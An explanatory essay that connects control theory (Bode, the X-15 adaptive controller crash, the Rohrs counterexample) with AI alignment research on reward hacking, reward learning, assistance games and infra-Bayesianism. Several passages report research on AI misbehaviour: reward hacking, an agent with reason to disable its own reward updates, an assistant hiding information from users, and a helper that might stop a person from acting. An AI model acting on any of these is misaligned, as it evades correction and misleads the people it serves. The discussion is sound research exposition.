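In 2022 Skalse and colleagues called two reward functions *hackable* if some policy is better than another under the first reward and worse under the second. They proved that if an agent can vary its action probabilities freely, even over a small range, any two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them scores all policies equally. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends this to errors in the transition model. The argument uses the direction of change that raises each score fastest at a given policy. Wherever these directions differ, some small change to the policy raises one score and lowers the other. If they are the same at every policy, the two scores rank all policies identically.

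For a fixed, finite list of policies, there is always a useful proxy reward that differs from the true reward but never reverses a true preference, apart from degenerate cases, while no such guarantee exists for transition models. The possible size of a reversal also differs between the two kinds of error. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent looks about 100 steps ahead. If every transition distribution is within 0.001 of the truth, the paper's simpler bound rules out only reversals larger than 10. If every reward is within 0.001 of the truth, the earlier bound for a ball of rewards rules out reversals larger than 0.1.

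A reversal may also be harmless, because it can be tiny or involve policies that no agent would choose. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the less strict definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, which counts a proxy as hackable only if optimising it leaves people worse off than a reference policy would. It proves that its repaired proxy is not hackable in this sense. Whether hacking is inevitable therefore depends on how it is defined.

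*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of methods, the true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation increases. This matches the single peak in the curves that Gao and colleagues measured, but it doesn't imply that every proxy produces a peak.

Other theorems concern what a reward model can learn. Suppose two thirds of people prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. To match these votes, each score would have to exceed the next by 0.69, but the differences around a loop must add up to zero, so no set of scores fits. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show that a reward model's avoidable error is the sum of two parts. One comes from treating different answers as the same, and the other from preferences that no scores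 can fit. A more detailed representation of the answers reduces the first part but can expose more loops and increase the second. In their experiments, the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

A developer can also avoid scores. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes methods that train a policy directly on pairwise preferences, which don't have to be consistent with any single set of scores.

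Widening a set of possible rewards to guarantee that it includes the true one can also make learning impossible. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) defines an "alignment dimension" that measures how rich a class of possible rewards is. If this dimension is infinite, no algorithm can reliably learn to pick good answers from a finite amount of data and a finite number of candidate answers. The proof uses pairs of answers in which either could be the good one, whatever the learner has seen about other pairs.

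### Is anything conserved?

The result closest to Bode's is about training on problems with checkable answers, where the objective is not in doubt. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) treats a language model as a mixture of problem-solving strategies. The strategies' probabilities add up to 1, so making one more likely makes others less likely.

Suppose 60% of problems can be solved only with strategy A and the other 40% only with strategy B, and each strategy always works on its own kind. A model that picks each strategy half the time solves 50% of problems on the first try and 99.9% within ten tries. If training makes it pick A 90% of the time, it solves 58% on the first try but only 86% within ten. On any single try, its success rates on the two kinds of problem always add up to 1.

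Liu proves that a gain on some problems must cause a loss on others exactly when one can assign each problem a positive weight so that all strategies have the same weighted success. The weighted total is then the same for every mixture of strategies, so it is conserved within the model. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem and better on some, no such weights exist, and success can rise on some problems without falling on others.

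The same algebra shows what a conservation law for objectives would require. Suppose the possible rewards are $r_1, \dots, r_n$, and some positive weights $y_i$ make $\sum_i y_i r_i(s,a)$ equal to the same constant $c$ for every state and action. Because return is linear in reward, every policy that runs forever then satisfies

$$\sum_i y_i\, J(\pi; P, r_i) = \frac{c}{1-\gamma},$$

and a gain under one reward always means a loss under another. This happens if, for example, the agent knows only that someone wants a door either open or shut. But most rival guesses about what a person wants have something in common. If the house might also catch fire, preventing the fire is better under both guesses, and the total is no longer fixed.

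Nobody appears to have found a general conservation law for uncertain objectives, and this example suggests that one would hold only in special cases. The X-29 teams could eventually prove that no better controller existed. Agent designers usually have no such proof, so an error that current methods don't protect against may still be avoidable.

### "Robust yet fragile"

Doyle has made the broader claim that making complex systems robust to the disturbances they are designed for makes them fragile to others. In 1999 he and the physicist Jean Carlson illustrated this with a model forest. A designer knows where sparks usually land and places firebreaks to save as many trees as possible on average. The best layout puts most of the protection where sparks are common. It limits fires there very well, but a large part of the forest can burn if sparks begin to land elsewhere or a firebreak has a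 gap.

Mark Newman, Michelle Girvan and Doyne Farmer replied in 2002 that a designer who gives extra weight to large losses can make disastrous fires much rarer. This suggests that part of the fragility comes from maximising an average. Their result assumes that sparks fall where the designer expects, so it doesn't settle what happens when they fall elsewhere. The general claim is also hard to test, because after any failure one can say that the disturbance was unexpected. Bode's integral proves a version of the claim for linear loops, but the forest only illustrates it.

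Protecting against errors in an objective doesn't always create a new weakness. A quantilizer limits even unforeseen harms, though it achieves lower expected utility. Ensembles of reward models fit Doyle's description better, since they don't protect against errors that all their members share. But Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments don't show that an ensemble makes those errors worse than a single reward model would.

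## Learning the unknown while acting

A fixed robust controller gives up performance to cover every plant in its uncertainty set, even after hours of data have ruled most of those plants out. Matni, in *What do we know about learning and the Linear Quadratic Regulator?*, contrasts machine learning, which uses data to reduce uncertainty, with robust control, which uses feedback to mitigate it. An *adaptive* controller does both by changing its settings while it runs the plant. An agent that uses people's reactions to learn what they want is in a similar position, because a mistake in learning changes its next action and therefore the data it receives next.

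### Steering and probing at once

Around 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum pointed out that when a plant is partly unknown, a control input both steers the plant and reveals something about how it responds. He used the term *dual control* for designing inputs that balance these two effects.

Suppose a car's speed error obeys $e_{t+1} = e_t + b u_t$, where $u_t$ is the correction. The throttle may be wired backwards, so $b$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The error starts at 1, and the goal is to minimize the sum of the squared errors after each of the next two steps. A certainty-equivalent controller treats $b$ as equal to its average, 0. It calculates that corrections have no effect, so it makes none and never learns $b$, and the sum is 2. A first correction of 0.01 would change the error to 0.99 or 1.01, which reveals $b$. The second correction could then remove the error,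 for a sum of about 1.

With noise, a tiny probe is not enough. If random disturbances have a standard deviation of 0.5, a larger probe identifies $b$ more reliably but disturbs the car more:

| Size of the first correction | Addition to the expected squared error | Chance of identifying $b$ correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 84% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 98% |

The best size for a probing signal depends on how long the controller can use what it learns. To find it exactly, a designer has to plan over every belief the controller might come to hold, which is intractable for all but small problems. Most practical adaptive controllers therefore act on their current estimates, sometimes adding a small probing signal.

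### The X-15

The third X-15, an American rocket plane, carried one of the first adaptive controllers. The plane flew from dense air to the edge of space, so a gain that suited one part of a flight was wrong for another. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the controller compared the plane's rotation with the response the designers wanted, and raised its gain until the controls began to oscillate on the verge of instability. The controller then adjusted the gain to keep that oscillation small.

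This worked well on most flights. The plane responded nearly the same way in almost all aerodynamic conditions, and the designers didn't need accurate aerodynamic data in advance. But the method finds the stability limit by operating at it, which leaves almost no margin. NASA reports that pilots' commands could lower the gain at bad moments, and that the gain sometimes rose above the critical value, which made the plane's motion diverge.

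On 15 November 1967 the plane broke up and killed its pilot, Michael Adams. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. A minute after launch, the motor of an experiment began to arc, and the electrical disturbance lasted nearly three minutes. The plane drifted sideways and went into a spin, then came out of it about half a minute later in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the adaptive system began to oscillate and drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed. The plane started to break up 17 seconds after that.

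Barshi and colleagues conclude that the arcing started the accident and that the loads from the oscillation destroyed the plane. They also blame managers, who had not required environmental tests of the experiment, and ground controllers, who continued the mission despite clear signs of malfunction. Adams had an extremely heavy workload and left the adaptive system on when he switched to manual control. Turning it off would probably have prevented the oscillation. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* also describes the control system as a contributor to the accident, and adds that the adaptive controller for the agency's Space Launch System rocket borrows ideas from that system. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) write in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* that this was the only aerospace accident to kill a crew member on a vehicle with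 adaptive flight control.

### A proof that left something out

The X-15's system came without a stability proof. By 1980 theorists had adaptive laws that did have proofs. A simple one applies to any plant $\dot y = ay + bu$ with $b > 0$, where $a$ and $b$ are otherwise unknown:

$$u = -ky, \qquad \dot k = \gamma y^2 .$$

The gain $k$ rises whenever the output $y$ is away from zero, at a rate that $\gamma$ sets. To see why this works, pick any fixed number $k^*$ with $bk^* > a$ and let $V = y^2 + (b/\gamma)(k - k^*)^2$. Then

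$$\dot V = 2(a - bk)\,y^2 + 2b\,(k - k^*)\,y^2 = -2\,(bk^* - a)\,y^2 ,$$

so $V$ never rises. The output and the gain therefore stay bounded, and the output dies away.

The proof assumes that the equation describes the plant completely and that nothing disturbs it. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, examined the standard laws of the time without those assumptions. Their best-known example is a stable plant with $a = -1$ and $b = 2$, plus two fast, heavily damped and seemingly harmless modes that the designer has left out. The adaptive loop could then become unstable under a sine-wave command at one particular frequency or an unmeasured disturbance at any frequency.

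The simple law above fails on the same plant. With the extra modes included, the loop is stable only while $k$ is below about 17. If a constant disturbance of 1 affects the output, the measured output settles near $1/(1+2k)$, which is never zero, so $k$ keeps rising. With $\gamma = 1$, $k$ reaches 17 in about two hours. Until then the measured error keeps shrinking, so the controller appears to be improving.

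Rohrs and colleagues traced the failures to two parts of the adaptive loop that have infinite gain. A small, persistent error can add up and move the controller's settings without limit. Because of the infinite gain, the small-gain theorem cannot guarantee stability with even the smallest amount of unmodelled dynamics. Safonov and Fan place this result beside Doyle's LQG example in the history of robust control, and describe the adaptive algorithms as having "vanishingly small robustness". The result was controversial for years. When a journal published the paper by Rohrs and colleagues in 1985, its editor added a commentary by Karl Åström because of the research the paper had prompted.

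### Limiting what the learner can change

Engineers repaired adaptive laws mainly by restricting the learning. The controller can stop adapting when the error is small enough to be noise, or it can pull its settings gently back towards default values. It can also keep them within a range fixed in advance, a method called *projection*. In the example, a cap of 10 on $k$ would keep the loop stable however long the disturbance lasted. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues use a form of projection in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* to prove robustness to unmodelled dynamics for linear plants whose state the controller can measure.

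Nguyen, at NASA's Ames Research Center, changed the adaptive law so that the loop behaves like a linear one when adaptation is very fast. Engineers can then analyse the loop with standard linear tools. He applied the modified law to the Rohrs example. Another design, L1 adaptive control, remained stable on a small unmanned aircraft in flight tests based on the same example.

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky redesigned the X-15's controller with modern methods. A conventional controller handles normal flight, and an adaptive one is meant to restore normal behaviour after a fault. The design also estimates how much of the error arises because the control surfaces have reached their limits, and doesn't adapt to that share. They simulated the accident as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one tail surface. Their reconstruction of the original system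 lost control of the aircraft, while the new system completed the manoeuvre.

Dydek and colleagues go further than their simulation supports when they conclude that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller. The simulation modeled an intermittent electrical fault as a simple loss of effectiveness, and left out the decisions by the pilot and ground controllers that were important in NASA's account.

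An agent that learns a reward could have a problem like the one in the Rohrs example. If people's reactions contain little information about some part of the reward, a small but consistent bias in those reactions could move the agent's estimate a long way. Capping how far the learned reward can move would help here too. But the cap on $k$ came from a calculated stability limit, and nobody has a comparable limit for a reward function.

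### The person as a sensor

Rohin Shah argues that feedback about values can do for an AI system what sensors do for a car. To program a car to drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles without sensors, a programmer would have to predict the weather, the friction of every stretch of road and the movements of every other vehicle, and small errors would accumulate. With sensors, the car only needs to detect when it is off course and correct itself. Theorems in control theory support this. For many motion tasks, a feedback controller can reach its goal even against an adversary that pushes with limited force, while such an adversary can typically defeat any plan fixed in advance.

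Shah compares trying to learn a complete utility function before acting to planning a whole drive blind. The function would have to give the right answer in situations no one has yet imagined. People's preferences also change with technology and circumstances, and those changes correspond to the disturbances. Shah concludes that any proposal for aligning AI needs a way to take in information about what people want in radically different circumstances. An agent could ask people directly, though he doesn't think the feedback has to be that explicit.

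He also sees problems with an obvious design, in which the agent keeps updating an estimate of the reward and always maximises the current estimate. The agent would expect future updates to move it away from what it currently values, so it would have a reason to disable them. People may also be unable to judge the questions that a much more capable system needs answered. Shah is fairly optimistic about this, because AI tools could help people judge, and because an agent facing such hard questions has probably already learned the simpler and more important parts of the reward.

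Shah himself points out a disanalogy that seems more serious. The driver knows the destination is Los Angeles, but people do not fully know what they want. Their feedback can be wrong even when they are honest and careful, so designers also have to look after the process by which people work out their goals.

The agent can also change the person who provides the measurement. Suppose a listener values an hour of jazz at 6 and an hour of pop at 4. A music service plays only pop for a year, and the listener comes to value pop at 7. Playing pop is now better than playing jazz by the listener's new tastes, but worse by the old ones. An engineer can check a suspect speedometer with a stopwatch and a measured mile, but no similar instrument shows which set of tastes the service should have followed. Standard assistance games assume that the person's reward parameters never change, so this question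 does not arise in them.

### An assistant that hides information

Even with fixed preferences, an assistant may have reasons to interfere with what a person sees. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study games in which the person and the assistant share a goal but each sees only part of the situation. An action *interferes with observations* if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give the person strictly more information. They find three reasons for a perfectly aligned assistant to interfere.

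One reason for an assistant to interfere with what a user sees is to pass on something only the assistant knows. Suppose a user asks for a list of the available versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with the rest of the system. If it can't send messages, its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. A user who knows this policy learns more from the shorter list than from the full one, because it shows which versions are compatible, though a user who doesn't know the policy sees only that there are fewer versions. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies without interference, if interference is judged by what a person can learn when they take the assistant's whole policy into account. If the assistant could message the user without limit or penalty, it would not need to edit the list.

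The assistant may also interfere with what the user sees to learn about their preferences. A user choosing between two similar computers reveals nothing about whether they prefer machines built for graphics or for general processing. If the assistant makes one look like a graphics machine, the choice becomes informative. The assistant no longer has this reason to interfere if the user can tell it what they prefer.

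The remaining reason is human error. A user must choose between two settings for a command. One is worth 0, and the other is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The full manual shows which setting is better and by how much. A short summary shows only which is better, so a user who reads it expects the better setting to be worth 4. Suppose the user picks the better setting with probability $1/(1 + e^{-\beta v})$, where $v$ is the expected difference in value and a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. With $\beta = 1$, a user who reads the summary picks correctly 98% of the time and gets $4 \times 0.982 = 3.93$ on average. A user who reads the manual picks correctly 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is 7, for an average of 3.86. The assistant therefore does better by showing the summary.

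This conclusion depends on the value of $\beta$:

| $\beta$ | Average value with the summary | Average value with the full manual |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.52 | 3.71 |
| 1 | 3.93 | 3.86 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 3.94 |

An assistant that assumes $\beta = 1$ when the user's true value is 0.5 hides the manual and leaves the user 0.19 worse off. The formula is also based on the assumption that people make more mistakes when less is at stake, and it leaves out the effort of reading, so a different model of error could reverse the result again.

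Emmons and colleagues also simulated a person choosing among five products, each with one attribute that the person saw and another that the assistant might see. When the assistant knew nothing extra, hiding products only did harm. The more it knew, the more products it was best to hide. When the person chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide four of the five and so make the choice for them.

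In these models, a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world, so Emmons and colleagues call the assistant's behavior interference rather than deception. Real users rarely know the policy. The researchers suggest that assistants could disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference.

### Helping to build an unknown house

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in toy settings with about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero*, by Laidlaw and colleagues, used a version of the building game Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house together, but only the person can see the plan. They work on a grid of $11 \times 10 \times 10$ cells, each of which is empty or holds one of nine kinds of block. Each correct placement or removal adds 1 to the reward, and each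 incorrect one subtracts 1.

An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, built almost nothing. Early in training, most of its guesses were wrong and lost reward, so it learned to do very little. Rewarding it only for its own correct actions helped slightly, but the researchers warn that such a reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the person from acting in order to do the work itself.

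AssistanceZero uses a neural network to estimate which block belongs in each cell and what the person will do next. A separate search simulates possible sequences of actions by both players and chooses the most promising one. The network updates its estimate of the house within each simulated sequence, so the search can in principle favour an action because of what the person's response would reveal. AssistanceZero is therefore an approximate form of dual control.

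The search also needs a good model of the person. The researchers compared eight, using recordings of five people. Models that assumed nearly optimal building predicted people's actions badly and built far too fast. The most useful ones combined imitation of real players with some planning. With such a simulated person, the researchers compared three ways of training an assistant on houses it had not seen before:

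| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Actions by the simulated person |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Trained to predict the builder's next action | 2.3% | 240 |
| Then trained to imitate an expert helper | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

Sixteen people then each built one house several times, with different helpers in random order. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and an expert human's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that it learned from corrections. When someone removed one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the rest.

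The experiment shows that an agent can act usefully while unsure which of an enormous number of possible goals is the right one. It does not address the harder problems, because each participant had an exact plan to follow, which the assistant could not change, and the reward had the same known form for every house. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare their method with full RLHF, which is hard to apply to single moves in a game like this. They propose to train chatbots similarly, by rewarding an assistant for completing a task that it has to discover over a whole conversation, which would give it a reason to ask clarifying questions.

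### Choosing what to ask

An agent that maximises expected reward can calculate what a question is worth. Let $V(a)$ be the value of action $a$ under the true objective. The value of question $q$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{answer}}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[V(a) \mid \text{answer}]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[V(a)] ,$$

and the agent should ask if this is more than the question costs. An answer that would not change the agent's action is worth nothing.

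Another approach is to ask the question that reduces uncertainty the most. He and Dragan choose driving environments this way because nobody knows in advance which ones the car will meet after release. They look only one question ahead to keep the calculation manageable.

The two approaches can conflict. Suppose an assistant is booking a train ticket. The traveller is equally likely to prefer a window or an aisle seat, and the right seat is worth 1. The traveller also has a 10% chance of needing a refund. A refundable ticket costs 10 extra, and needing a refund without one costs 200. Asking about the seat resolves one bit of uncertainty, while asking about the refund resolves only 0.47 bits. But the answer about the seat is worth 0.5 and the answer about the refund is worth 9, because an assistant that doesn't know whether a refund will be needed should always pay the extra 10, and knowing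 reduces the average extra cost to 1.

Pure worst-case planning can undervalue asking questions. The delivery robot from earlier gains 1 by crossing a lawn, unless the owner minds, and then it loses 50. Suppose it loses 0.1 by asking the owner.

| Plan | Owner doesn't mind | Owner minds | Worst value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cross | 1 | −50 | −50 | 50 |
| Ask, then cross if allowed | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

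A maximin robot stays where it is and never asks, because in the worst case the owner says no and the robot has lost 0.1 by asking when it would have stayed anyway. If there is a 1% chance that the owner minds, asking is worth 0.89 on average, compared with 0.49 for crossing without asking. Minimax regret also favours asking, because it includes the loss from staying when the owner wouldn't have minded the robot crossing.

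Under maximin, asking a question does have value when no default is safe. If someone wants a door either open or shut, and a wrong guess is worth nothing, an answer raises the guaranteed value. But this assumes that the objective stays the same after the answer. A planner that lets nature choose a new reward at every step, as with the rectangular sets described earlier, treats the answer as irrelevant to later rewards. Similarly, a worst-case controller would not probe the backwards throttle if it assumed that the throttle's direction could change at every step. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent avoids the problem by using a separate rule to decide when to consult its mentor.

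### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Most guarantees for learning agents assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is true. The real world is much larger than any model an agent can hold, so this is rarely realistic. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced *infra-Bayesianism* in 2020 to weaken the assumption. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a *set* $B$ of probability distributions, and it can leave some matters completely open. The agent judges a policy $\pi$ by its worst expected utility over the set:

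$$V_B(\pi) = \min_{\mu \in B} \mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}[U] .$$

This is the maximin rule that Gilboa and Schmeidler derived from axioms. The full theory uses more general objects than sets of distributions, so that an agent can update its beliefs without abandoning its earlier plans.

Suppose a machine shows a 0 or a 1 every second, and the agent can bet 1 on the next digit or sit out. Every other digit is 0. The rest come from a process too complicated for the agent to model. A Bayesian agent's hypotheses must predict every digit, so all of them are false, and the usual proofs that the agent will learn do not apply. An infra-Bayesian agent can hold the hypothesis "every other digit is 0, and the rest could be anything", which is true, though incomplete. The worst outcome of a bet on an unpredictable digit is a loss, so the agent bets only on the predictable ones and is certain to gain 1 every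 two seconds.

An agent normally starts with several such hypotheses and must learn which one to rely on. Its *regret* under $B$ is the gap between the best value any policy could guarantee if the agent knew $B$ and the value it actually achieves. If total regret grows more slowly than time, the average gap shrinks to zero. The true world then only has to lie inside one of the sets, just as a perturbation block can include dynamics no engineer thought of. Using regret also restores the agent's reason to explore, because even though it is pessimistic about what each hypothesis leaves open, it still loses value by not finding out which hypothesis holds.

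*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) proves upper and lower bounds on this regret when nature can pick a new distribution from the set at every step, in response to everything that has happened so far. The bounds are close enough to determine which classes of hypotheses an agent can learn with average regret that falls as a power of time, though they don't match exactly. Some hypotheses in the paper have one recommended action for each state. Such a hypothesis predicts only that this action's reward, plus a score for the state it leads to, will reach a certain average. It predicts nothing about other actions.

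The bounds concern how much experience an agent needs, and the paper does not provide an efficient algorithm. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports that such agents have an advantage in the worst case, which is what they are built to optimise. The approach also shares maximin's weaknesses. A hypothesis that leaves too much open guarantees very little, and the agent can meet its regret bound while achieving no more than that. Exploration is also difficult, because no learner can keep its regret low if one early mistake can do permanent damage.

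Infra-Bayesianism mainly addresses uncertainty about the environment. In the 2025 paper *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, the sets contain joint distributions over the next state and the reward, so the reward can be uncertain too. But the agent sees the reward after each action, and every reward lies between 0 and 1. If only a person knows the objective, a designer could add it to the environment as a hidden variable, but taking the worst case would then mean comparing rival objectives, which brings back maximin's scale problem. The agent would also need a hypothesis about how the person's behaviour depends on the objective. That hypothesis could be partial, for example that the person's choices are reliable on familiar questions and could be anything on the rest. It would be easier to defend than a complete model of human error, but the paper's bounds do not cover an agent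 that never observes its reward.
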